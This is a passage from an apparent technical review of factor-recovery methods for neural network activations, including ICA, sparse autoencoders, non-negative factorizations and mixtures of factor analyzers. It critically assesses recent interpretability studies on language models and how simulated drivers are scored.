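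ICA determines the sources up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the result to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and to Comon's 1994 work on ICA, and they give a short proof for smooth densities. For two sources, suppose that the rotated variables y1 and y2 were also independent. Their joint log density would then be a function of y1 plus a function of y2, and its mixed second derivative would be zero everywhere. For a rotation by θ, that derivative is, up to sign,

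sin θ cos θ [ℓ1″(z1) − ℓ2″(z2)],

where ℓ1 and ℓ2 are the log densities of the sources. Rotations by multiples of 90 degrees make it zero, but they only swap the sources or flip their signs. At any other angle, it is zero for all values of z1 and z2 only if both second derivatives equal the same constant, and only Gaussians have a constant second derivative. A single non-Gaussian source is therefore enough to fix the angle of a pair.

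ICA returns components whether or not the data contain independent sources. On purely Gaussian data, it picks directions that look non-Gaussian by chance, and a new sample will give different ones. Repeating the analysis on fresh inputs is a simple check.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

Drivers can reach a layer through many nonlinear steps, so a more general model is x = f(z), where f is any smooth invertible function. Independence is then not enough to identify the drivers. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two variables x1 and x2, let g be the probability, given x1, that x2 falls below its observed value. For continuous variables, g is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x1 is, so it is independent of x1. The pair x1 and g are therefore independent components, and starting from x2, or from almost any combination of x1 and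 x2, gives another such pair.

In the first example in this report, h1 = a1 + a2 and h2 = a2 + a3. If the upstream units are Gaussian, the construction returns h1 and a rescaled version of h2 − 0.5 h1. These are independent, but neither is an upstream unit. Assuming non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, because applying a nonlinear function to a variable can give it any distribution.

Additional information can restore identifiability. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the analyst also observes a variable u that changes the distributions of the drivers. This variable could be a time index, the recent past of a sequence or a class label. The drivers must be independent given u, though they may be dependent overall. The algorithm trains a neural network to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u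 shuffled, and certain hidden features of that network estimate the drivers.

Their theorem requires u to have a strong and varied effect on the drivers' distributions. For n drivers, at least 2n + 1 values of u must have effects that differ in a precise sense, so ten drivers need 21 values. Changing only the mean and variance of Gaussian drivers is too simple to meet this condition. If the condition holds, the method recovers each driver up to an invertible function of that driver alone. Roughly, each value of u adds its own set of independence constraints, and a single function f has to satisfy them all.

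These guarantees hold only as the sample size tends to infinity. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that this gives practitioners no guidance on how much data they need. For a language model, u might be the language of the document or the position of the token. Text is plentiful, but the assumption that the drivers are independent given u is harder to justify.

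Training may remove some of the nonlinearity by itself. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies classification when the true label probabilities are the softmax of a linear function of the drivers. It proves that if the network's final layer has at least as many dimensions as that function depends on, the part of the layer that affects the output is linear in the drivers at the best possible loss. With fewer dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear. Next-token prediction is also classification, with the vocabulary as the labels, so the result gives some reason to use linear methods on a language model's final layer. But it doesn't cover earlier layers, and it assumes perfect training and a form for the true probabilities that nobody has verified for text.

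### Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Basic ICA allows no more sources than units. Sparse dictionary learning can have many more factors than units, provided that few of them are active at once. The model is

x = b + Wz + error,

where b is a constant vector, W has p rows and k columns with k larger than p, and at most s entries of z are nonzero on any input. Each column of W is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that fits this model to activations. The motivation for using one is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

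Sparsity can identify drivers that correlations miss, as in this example with two units and three drivers. The drivers' directions are 120 degrees apart, rotated so that each driver affects both units. Exactly one driver is active on each input, all three are active equally often, and their strengths have the same distribution. The data then lie on three rays from the origin, which give the drivers' directions. But the correlation between the two units is zero, so factor analysis would find no shared factor.

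Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as the average over inputs of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, with x̂ = b + Wz.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes total factor activity, and λ sets the balance between the two. Implementations often fix the length of each column of W. Otherwise, doubling a column and halving its factor's activity would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

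This loss has a direct reading as a latent-variable model. Suppose that each factor has an exponential distribution with mean τ and that the errors are Gaussian with variance σ² in every unit. The negative log probability of the activations and factors together is then

‖x − b − Wz‖² / (2σ²) + Σⱼ zⱼ / τ + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² and dropping the constant gives the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²/τ. Minimizing this loss over z for a given input finds the most probable factor values, which play the same role as the posterior mean in factor analysis. Many of these values are exactly zero, although the exponential distribution almost never produces a zero.

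Classical algorithms carry out this inference for every input. They alternate between finding sparse codes z for a fixed dictionary and updating the dictionary for fixed codes, as K-SVD does. One way to find a code is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the dictionary column that best matches the activations, refits the coefficients, and repeats with what is left until it has s columns.

An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, a function that computes all the factors in one pass:

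z = f(W_enc x + b_enc).

Here f is a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the s largest values, known as TopK. Gradient descent trains the encoder and the dictionary together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call this amortized inference, since the SAE learns one mapping for all inputs instead of solving for each input separately. The mapping is only approximate because, with more factors than units, the encoder cannot make its linear reading of each factor insensitive to all the others. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and only the first factor is active, with a value of 1, projecting the activations onto the second direction still gives 0.6. Matching pursuit would avoid this error by subtracting the first factor's contribution before looking for another factor.

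The penalty also shrinks the estimated factor values toward zero. For a single active factor with true value a and a column of length 1, the loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a value of 1 becomes 0.9, and any value below 0.1 becomes 0. TopK avoids this shrinkage by limiting the number of active factors directly.

#### When sparse factors are unique

Whether the code is unique for a known dictionary is a separate question from whether the dictionary itself is unique. To test the code's uniqueness, suppose that z and z′ each have at most s active factors and produce the same activations. Their difference has at most 2s nonzero entries, and W maps it to zero. If every set of 2s columns of W is linearly independent, written spark(W) > 2s, the difference must be zero, so z = z′. The three directions in the plane meet this condition for one active driver but not for two, because a plane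 cannot contain four linearly independent directions.

With noise, W must satisfy a stronger condition, restricted isometry, which means that it approximately preserves the length of every sparse vector. Intuitively, any small set of columns must be close to orthogonal. Checking this directly is infeasible for a real SAE, because a dictionary of 4,096 columns contains more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40.

The dictionary also has to be learned from the data. Zhou and Klindt credit a 2015 paper by Hillar and Sommer with extending uniqueness to learned dictionaries. Their own theorem concerns the code and shows that if a classifier's labels depend on sparse drivers through a projection that satisfies the spark condition, a perfectly trained network preserves enough information to recover every driver. An SAE still has to find the right dictionary, and in their simulations unsupervised recovery got worse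 as more drivers were active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness even when there are more features than dimensions and the analyst doesn't know how many features there are. The proof assumes a limited number of features per input and at least as many inputs as features.

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability so that analysts can test it on a real network, where the true factors are unknown. Two SAEs trained separately on the same data should learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Their theorem guarantees this if reconstruction error is low, restricted isometry holds for the combinations of factors that occur, and those combinations are varied enough. Two factors that always appear together would violate this last condition. They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, because for some dictionaries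 two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different codes.

On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, matched directions from two TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But the sets of active factors overlapped by only 40 percent (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either). Allowing negative factor values raised the overlap to 63 percent. A more powerful encoder, which had made runs on synthetic data almost identical, reduced the reconstruction error on Pythia but lowered the overlap to 38 percent. Standard SAEs are therefore not clearly stable across runs, and even if they were, two runs could agree on the wrong factors.

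Korznikov and colleagues identify a bias toward frequent features as another typical failure. A feature that is active on one input in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to give it a column.

### Non-negative factors

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) assumes that factors can only add. The activations for n inputs form a matrix X with one column per input. NMF approximates X as WZ, where W and Z have no negative entries and are chosen to minimize the total squared error. Since nothing can cancel, each input is modeled as a sum of parts. In images of faces, the parts can be eyes and noses.

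NMF suits ReLU units, whose activations are never negative, but many language models use activation functions that can go slightly below zero. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) therefore drops the non-negativity constraint on the loadings and keeps it on the factor values. Its algorithm alternates between two steps. It computes the best loadings W for the current factor values Z by ordinary least squares, then multiplies each entry of Z by a positive ratio that lowers the error without changing the entry's sign. Finally, it keeps only the largest loadings of each factor and sets the rest to zero.

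Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Donoho and Stodden (2004) with analysing when NMF is unique. Simple algebra shows that full-rank W and Z are unique, up to the order and scale of the factors, if every factor has at least one unit that it alone drives and at least one input on which it alone is active. Any other exact solution with the same number of factors has the form WR and R⁻¹Z for some invertible matrix R. If one factor alone drives a unit, that unit's row of W has a single positive entry, so the corresponding row of WR is a positive multiple of a row of R. WR must be non-negative, and every factor has such a unit, so R has no negative entries. The same reasoning applied to the inputs shows that R⁻¹ has no negative entries. The only non-negative matrices with non-negative inverses are those that reorder and rescale, so any other solution has the same factors in a different order or scale.

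Non-negativity alone doesn't fix the axes, because this argument also depends on W and Z having some zero entries. If every entry were positive, a small enough mixing of the factors would leave them all positive, and there would be infinitely many solutions.

With semi-non-negative factorization the ambiguity always remains unless the analyst adds another constraint. For two factors with loading vectors w1 and w2,

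w1 z1 + w2 z2 = w1 (z1 + z2) + (w2 − w1) z2.

If only the factor values must be non-negative, factors z1 and z2 with loadings w1 and w2 can be replaced by z1 + z2 and z2 with loadings w1 and w2 − w1. The new factor values are also non-negative, and the loadings are allowed to be negative. Requiring sparse loadings can settle the choice in some cases. If w1 and w2 involve separate groups of units, w2 − w1 involves both groups, so it is less sparse than w2. Full NMF also requires non-negative loadings, so it cannot represent a driver that suppresses a unit.

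Non-negativity can also align individual units with drivers during training. Zhou and Klindt prove this for a classifier with as many units as drivers, when each driver has an exponential distribution given the label. The proof assumes that the units' variances are fixed and that training favours small activations. Suppose two independent drivers each have mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that follows one of them has an average squared activation of 2, the variance plus the squared mean. A unit that adds both with weights of 0.71 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41 and its average squared activation is 3. The average squared activation is therefore smallest when each unit follows one driver. In their tests, the alignment became substantially worse when drivers could take negative values.

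### Correlated, hierarchical and dense drivers

Real drivers are unlikely to satisfy any of these assumptions exactly. For example, snow and skis are correlated in photographs, but ICA's whitening step forces its estimates to be uncorrelated. If two drivers have a correlation of 0.5, the best pair of uncorrelated estimates has an average correlation of 0.97 with the matching drivers, and each estimate also has a correlation of 0.26 with the other driver. If the drivers have a correlation of 0.9, the best average falls to 0.85. One generalization of nonlinear ICA, described in Hyvärinen and colleagues' 2023 review, allows dependent drivers as long as the auxiliary variable doesn't change the dependence.

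Sparse methods don't require independence, but their penalty favours merging drivers that often occur together. Suppose snow and skis have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both active with value 1. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single column of length 1 pointing halfway between them reconstructs the input equally well with a value of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, training will favour adding a "snow and skis" factor to the other two. NMF can separate the two drivers despite their correlation if some images contain only snow and others only skis, though such images may be rare.

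A hierarchy is a more serious problem. Suppose one driver is active for every animal and another is added for dogs. The dog driver never occurs without the animal driver, which breaks both the condition of Nelson and colleagues and the NMF condition that each factor must appear alone. If z_A and z_D are the two drivers' values, with z_D never larger than z_A, then

w_A z_A + w_D z_D = w_A (z_A − z_D) + (w_A + w_D) z_D.

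The right-hand side replaces "animal" and "dog" with "animal other than a dog" and "dog, including everything it shares with animals". It fits exactly and has non-negative factor values. If the two drivers are equally strong on dog inputs, z_A − z_D is zero there, so only one factor is active instead of two and sparsity favours the replacement. In an SAE, this produces a factor that seems to represent animals but is inactive on dogs, which researchers call feature absorption.

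ICA may have the same bias. If 20 percent of inputs mention animals and 5 percent mention dogs, the correlation is 0.46 between the original on-off drivers but only −0.10 between the replacements. In their semi-non-negative study, Shafran and colleagues recover some hierarchy by factorizing the learned factors again, which groups JavaScript and Python under programming.

Dense drivers are active on almost every input. A token's position in its text is a plausible example. ICA can handle a dense driver if it isn't Gaussian, and position is roughly uniform when all texts have the same length. In an SAE, a dense driver adds to the sparsity penalty or takes up one of the s active factors on almost every input. If the driver varies in both directions and factor values can't be negative, the SAE also needs two opposite columns to represent it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves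 that, under some further conditions, an SAE can recover all true features when they are so sparse that almost every input has only one. With less sparsity, recovered features can shrink or vanish.

In NMF, a dense driver makes the other factors ambiguous. Because the dense driver is always present, the other factors never appear alone, and a little of its loading vector can be added to theirs without making any entry negative. An analyst could first remove a few dense factors with factor analysis, which doesn't need sparsity, and then fit a sparse model to the remainder.

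Comparing methods can expose some of these errors. When drivers are correlated or dense, ICA and SAEs tend to fail differently, so a factor that both find is more credible than one that depends on a single assumption. Agreement is weaker evidence when drivers form a hierarchy, because independence, sparsity and non-negativity can all lead to the same wrong split.

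## Factors found in language models

A factor found in a language model may correspond to a cause that the units share, reflect a regularity in the texts the researchers chose, or just be a useful direction for steering the model. To test whether a factor matters, researchers usually switch off the units involved, or push the activations along the factor, and measure how the output changes. These interventions show how the units affect the rest of the network, but not why they vary together, so a large effect on the output is only indirect evidence of a shared driver.

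Some earlier factorizations used image classifiers. In *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Saini and Papalexakis (2018) applied NMF to a small network that recognized handwritten digits. They factorized the pixels and the activations of two hidden layers together, and required each image to have the same factor values in all three. A factor could then combine a round shape common to 0, 6 and 9 with the units that respond to it. The network recognized 83 percent of test digits after training on a quarter of the data, compared with 95 percent after training on all of it. The same number of factors reproduced the less trained network with less error, and Saini and Papalexakis concluded that poor training goes with activity of lower rank. However, the error would also fall if a poorly trained network had smaller activations. The factors were tied to shapes in the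 images from the start because they had to reproduce the pixels, and Saini and Papalexakis ran no interventions on them.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

The application closest to classical factor analysis is the 2026 study in which Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of factor analyzers to the residual stream. Each region r has its own centre, or centroid, μᵣ and its own loadings Wᵣ. To generate an activation, the model picks region r with probability πᵣ, draws values z for that region's factors, and computes

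x = μᵣ + Wᵣz + ε.

The leftovers ε have the same unique variances Ψ in every region.

For a real activation, the analyst has to infer the region. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from region r, called the region's responsibility for x, is

Rᵣ(x) = πᵣ p(x | r) / Σₛ πₛ p(x | s),

where p(x | r) is the Gaussian density with mean μᵣ and covariance WᵣWᵣᵀ + Ψ. The factor values within a region are the posterior mean from ordinary factor analysis, computed from the deviation x − μᵣ.

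In a two-unit example, two equally probable regions each have one factor and unique variances of 1. Region A has its centroid at (0, 0) and loadings of (2, 2), so the units rise and fall together. Region B has its centroid at (4.5, 4.5) and loadings of (2, −2), so one unit rises as the other falls. The activation (3, 3) is twice as far from A's centroid as from B's, but it lies in the direction in which A varies most. A's responsibility is therefore 0.78 and B's is 0.22. Within A, the estimated factor value is 1.33, which accounts for 2.67 of each unit's activation and leaves 0.33 unexplained.

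Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on text from The Pile, a large public collection. They fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to each of four layers, two from Google's open model Gemma-2-2B and two from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Every region had 10 factors. They chose the starting centroids with K-means, an algorithm that groups points around the nearest of K centres. The starting method affects the solution. In a comparison of three starting methods, the average distance between the final centroids ranged from 72 to 144.

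#### Broad and narrow regions

The researchers sampled 50 regions from each mixture and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, label them from 25 typical contexts. Narrow regions covered a single token or pattern, such as the word "in", while broad ones covered a theme, such as films or emotions. In Gemma, larger mixtures had a greater share of narrow regions, but most of Llama's regions were still broad in the mixture with 32,000 regions. Neighbouring regions often had related themes. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger "emotions" neighbourhood.

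The current token is an obvious candidate for the shared driver of a narrow region. The residual stream starts as a vector representing that token, so changing the token changes many coordinates at once. The driver of a film region is less clear, because separate responses to words common in film reviews could produce the region without a single internal signal for films.

The factors describe variation inside a region. In a region centred on the word "National", pushing activations along one loading vector promoted "League", "Football" and "Hockey", while another promoted "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". These lists are easy to interpret, but a different rotation would give different ones, because rotation ambiguity applies within every region. The ambiguity also makes the study's counts of "semantic" and "syntactic" loadings hard to interpret. Human annotators agreed only weakly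 on those labels, with an average kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reconstruction error better shows how much the factors contribute, because it doesn't depend on the rotation. On 10 million activations from Wikipedia, replacing each activation with its nearest K-means centroid gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture with the same number of regions. Ten factors per region therefore removed roughly a quarter to a third of the error. That is a lot for 10 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it suggests that many coordinates do vary together within regions, although most of the variation within regions remains.

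SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than the largest mixture at two of the four layers and a higher error at the other two. The claim in the study's discussion that SAEs did better throughout contradicts its own figures. On interpretability, measured as the share of an activation's parts that annotators could make sense of, weighted by length, the mixture scored 0.96 and SAEs scored 0.29. However, the mixture has only two parts to judge, a centroid and an offset, while an SAE can have dozens. Annotators also used different criteria, judging a mixture's offset by whether it placed the activation among similar texts and an SAE factor by whether it matched a description written in advance.

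#### Localization

Localization tests check whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given variable. If it has, replacing that part with its value from another input should change the model's answer accordingly. Shafran and colleagues used two sets of tasks from MIB, a benchmark for such methods. In RAVEL, the variable is a fact about an entity, such as its continent, language or country. In MCQA, it is the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

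The 12 large mixtures played no part in these tests. The researchers trained small ones, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training texts and reported the best of several settings. They then used labelled examples to learn which centroids and loadings to replace, so the procedure as a whole was supervised, as it was for SAEs. The comparison included two methods that rely on labels more directly. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which coordinates to replace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a whole subspace. The scores are accuracies in percent:

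| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
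| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat SAEs on all eight tasks. DAS beat the mixture on six of them, including the multiple-choice tasks, where it led by 12 and 21 points. DBM beat the mixture on three tasks, and even PCA beat it on Llama's multiple-choice task.

A further test on Gemma separated the factors' contribution from the centroids'. When the researchers replaced only the centroids, the RAVEL scores hardly changed, but accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80 to 39 percent. This is the study's best evidence that the factors themselves affect the model's output. The position of the correct answer is a real property of the input, and Gemma's output depends on it, so a factor that encodes it comes close to being a shared driver. But the benchmark's questions follow much the same format and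 vary in only a few respects, so almost any summary of the variation might contain a direction for the answer's position. PCA scored nearly as well as the mixture on this task.

#### Steering

Steering means changing activations while the model writes, so as to push the text toward a concept. Shafran and colleagues steered with centroids, replacing the activation x with

(1 − α)x + αμᵣ.

The models generated eight continuations of the opening words "I think that" at each of 15 values of α. Another language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best value of α.

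For comparison, the researchers added SAE directions or difference-in-means directions to the activation. A difference-in-means direction is the average activation on texts about a concept minus the average on neutral texts. The mixture did better in most settings, with a median score about twice as high on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although Llama's layer 8 was an exception. Scores were low overall. In a preliminary test on one Gemma layer, centroids averaged 0.24 out of a possible 2, and SAE directions averaged 0.195. Adding the centroids to the activation, instead of moving it toward them, lowered their average to 0.12.

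These scores aren't evidence about the factors, because steering used only the centroids. A centroid is roughly the typical activation for a kind of text. Moving an activation part of the way toward it makes the model more likely to produce such text, whatever caused the original texts to cluster there.

### ICA and "functional networks"

Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Neuroscientists use independent component analysis (ICA) to find sets of voxels that follow a common time course, which they call functional networks. Liu and colleagues (2025) apply ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, treating each model's units like voxels and its tokens like moments in time. For each component, they keep the units with large loadings.

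The units are the outputs of the MLPs, 9,216 in all for GPT-2. Each layer's MLP applies an activation function to every hidden unit and then combines the results to produce its outputs. Because the analysis pools all the layers, a component can reflect the influence of early units on later ones instead of a separate source that drives both.

To check whether the networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted 10 template networks from 100 texts and then ran ICA separately on each of 100 new texts. They did this with news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. A new network counted as a match if its overlap with a template (the number of units in both, divided by the number in either) exceeded 0.2. They chose this threshold because networks with this much overlap looked similar by eye. In GPT-2, most templates had dozens of matches for each kind of text. In Qwen, only two recurred often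 in more than two kinds. In ChatGLM3, there were only 19 matches in total. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so 10 components per text are too few. Until the analysis is repeated with more components and longer texts, it is equally possible that the larger models have few stable networks of this kind.

#### What masking does

Switching off the selected units can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 classified 86 percent of news articles correctly, but its accuracy fell to 57 percent when the 36 units of one network were switched off. For six of the ten networks, switching off the units had little effect, and accuracy stayed above 83 percent. Two networks had 15 units each, but accuracy was 85 percent with one switched off and 68 percent with the other, so the number of units doesn't explain the difference.

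When all ten networks were masked, which together contain less than 2 percent of GPT-2's units, accuracy on the news task was 56 percent. Masking a random 15 percent of units left it at 85 percent. This is a demanding control in size, because the random set is many times larger, but it doesn't match the selected units for activity. ICA loadings depend on each unit's scale unless the analyst standardizes the units first, so a unit whose activity varies widely can pass the threshold for several components. Switching off the most active units may damage a model whether or not they form a group. A better control would mask the same number of units outside the networks, from the same layers and with similar variance.

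Liu and colleagues ran no random control on the other two models, where masking reduced many task scores to exactly zero. Several of these tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of zero means that the model no longer produced usable answers, which suggests a general breakdown rather than the loss of a particular function.

In the reverse experiment, they kept only the units in the networks and masked the rest. With 512 components, 1,606 units were enough for GPT-2 to match its original accuracy on news. On a test of grammatical acceptability, it scored 0.78 with 256 components (2,109 units) but only 0.61 with 512 components (1,409 units). The number of units kept may therefore matter more than the number of networks.

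#### Pruning

The same approach can help decide which units to remove from a model to make it smaller. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) standardize each unit first and analyse one layer at a time, which avoids two of the problems above. They also switch to spatial ICA, which treats units, not tokens, as the samples. Spatial ICA looks for patterns of loadings that are independent across units and doesn't require the factors to be independent across inputs, so ICA's justification for identifying independent drivers doesn't apply to its components.

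The researchers ran this analysis on 3,200 text samples in groups of 40, extracted 128 networks from each group, and kept every unit that appeared in any of these networks. They pooled the results because the units in a network can change with the text sample. This variation suggests that the networks partly reflect regularities in the particular texts.

The best competing method, FLAP, ranks units by how much their activity fluctuates and adds a constant to compensate for what it removes. When both methods used this compensation and removed 20 percent of the model, ICA was slightly better on most measures. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) rose from 11.3 to 15.8 with ICA and to 16.3 with FLAP. At 30 percent, FLAP was better in 13 of 14 comparisons across Vicuna and LLaMA2. The pruning results include no baseline that keeps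 a random set of units. They show that ICA is a reasonable way to select units, but that a simple measure of fluctuation does about as well without using shared activity.

#### Identifying model families

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use functional networks to detect whether one model derives from another. They run both models on the same 10 texts and extract 64 networks from each model. They average the activity of each network's units at every token, then compute the rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other. The final score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, averaged over the texts.

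LLaMA2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. Llemma, a LLaMA2 model trained on a further 700 billion tokens, scored 0.83 against the chat version. Two independently trained models with LLaMA2's architecture scored only 0.30 and 0.21. Comparisons with unrelated models such as these are an important control, because the highest of thousands of correlations will be well above zero by chance.

The score seems useful for identifying copies, but it is weak evidence that the networks are meaningful groupings. A lightly fine-tuned copy has nearly the same activations as the original, so averages over almost any group of units, chosen the same way in both models, would also correlate. A test with random groups of units would show whether the networks improve on arbitrary groupings, but the main comparisons don't include one.

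Comparisons between models of different sizes are more informative about causes. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 against the 3B model from the same family and 0.46 against the 1.5B model, compared with 0.38 against the unrelated LLaMA3-8B. The smaller Qwen models have different dimensions, so they cannot be simple fine-tuned copies of the 7B model. They more likely share its training data and tokenizer. If the activity of networks in two such models rises and falls together, the networks are probably responding to the same property of the text. That property could be a shared driver, although the score doesn't identify it. The gap between related and unrelated models is also small here.

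### Groups of neurons from semi-non-negative factorization

Shafran and colleagues (2025) factorized the hidden units of one MLP at a time. These units are easier to trace to their causes than units from several layers, because whatever makes a group of them active together must come from the layer's input.

The dataset was small, with 10 sentences written by a language model for each of 20 concepts. The researchers fitted between 100 and 400 factors to the activations on all the tokens. In Llama and Gemma, they kept only the largest 1 percent of each factor's loadings. Because the sentences came from a list of concepts, factors that match concepts are partly a result of how the researchers built the dataset.

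They therefore tested the factors on new sentences. A language model described each factor from the texts on which it was most active, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the factors matched activations on the fitting sentences more closely than on the neutral ones. Large public SAEs did about as well, and SAEs with the same number of factors trained on the same 200 sentences did worse. The groups evidently respond to something that extends beyond the original texts, though a factor can pass this test with a poor match on the fitting sentences if its match on the neutral ones is even worse.

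#### Steering with groups of neurons

The steering test was similar to the one in the mixture study but used the factors themselves. The researchers amplified each of 100 factors at seven strengths and in both directions, generated eight continuations for each setting, and kept the best-scoring of the 14 settings. The factors did better than SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means directions.

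The comparison with SAEs has some weaknesses. The SAEs trained on the small dataset were unstable, and many of their factors never became active. Shafran and colleagues think that more tuning would improve them. The public SAEs were trained on far more data, but they reconstruct the MLP's output instead of its hidden units, and their factors came from a much wider range of concepts. The result shows that a small factorization can find effective directions with little data, but not that these directions correspond to causes better than SAE directions do.

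#### The weekday neurons

The most detailed evidence comes from sentences about units of time. The factors for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. The factors for Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the factors for other days. Factors picked at random had little overlap with any of the day factors.

Shafran and colleagues then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens before the softmax. Amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying a single day's own neurons raised that day's logit, by 0.5 for Tuesday and 4.5 for Thursday, and lowered almost all the others. The exceptions were between neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's logit by 0.6, and Saturday's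 raised Sunday's by 0.7.

The results for single days are convincing because a general disturbance would be unlikely to favour the right day seven times out of seven. It is harder to tell whether the core neurons are specific to weekdays. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so a rise of five or six in the weekday logits matters only if the logits of other tokens rise less, and the study gives figures only for the days. Amplifying a random group of neurons of the same size, and comparing weekdays with other tokens, would settle the question.

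The experiment shows at most that the core neurons have a common effect, not a common cause. The layer's input may contain a single direction for "day of the week" that drives them all, or some neurons may respond to the names of days and others to words that often appear nearby, such as "on" or "next". To find out, researchers would have to look at the weights that feed these neurons, or change the layer's input and see which of them respond.

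## Tests on simulated data with known factors

A factor can steer a language model or match a concept without being one of the causes of the model's activations, and the true causes in a real network are usually unknown. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the causes, so researchers can measure how many of them a method finds.

### Building and scoring a test

The experimenter chooses the number of drivers, the loading of each driver on each unit and the amount of private noise in each unit. A random number generator supplies the drivers' values for many inputs. Each unit's activation is the sum of these values weighted by the unit's loadings, plus its noise. The experimenter then fits the method to the activations alone, pairs the fitted factors with the true drivers and scores how well they agree. The factors need pairing because most methods return them in an arbitrary order, and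 some with arbitrary signs.

Two scores can differ widely for the same fit. Suppose there are three units and two drivers, with loading directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). One method returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.87, 0.5), matching one driver exactly and missing the other by 30 degrees. Another method returns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), the true directions rotated by 45 degrees.

The subspace angle compares the planes spanned by the true and fitted directions. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the true and fitted subspaces, respectively, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. The largest angle is 30 degrees for the method with one exact direction and 0 degrees for the method with rotated directions. This score suits factor analysis, which determines only the subspace.

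The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares individual factors. The analyst computes the cosine similarity between every fitted direction and every true one, ignoring signs, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The MCC is the average similarity across these pairs. It is 0.93 for the method with one exact direction and 0.71 for the rotated solution, even though the rotated solution recovers the subspace perfectly. Some researchers compute the MCC from correlations between true and estimated factor values instead.

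Without the one-to-one rule, a single fitted factor can count as a match for several drivers. If two drivers' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a factor whose direction is halfway between them has a similarity of 0.95 with each. An analyst who matched each driver to its nearest factor would conclude that the method had found both.

For drivers that are active on only some inputs, the F1 score measures whether a factor is active at the right times. Suppose a driver is active on 50 of 1,000 inputs, and its matched factor is active on 60, of which 40 are correct. Precision, the share of the factor's activity that is correct, is 40/60 = 0.67. Recall, the share of the driver's activity that the factor catches, is 40/50 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

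F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

Plain accuracy would be 97 percent here, but a factor that was never active would also reach 95 percent. Its F1 would be zero.

### Sparse autoencoders on independent features

SAE researchers call the built-in drivers features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 units, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more times as many factors as units. Each feature was active independently of the others, and about 20 were active on a typical input. The activations were the sum of the active features, with no added noise. Every SAE had 3,200 factors and a target of 20 active ones, matching the simulated data.

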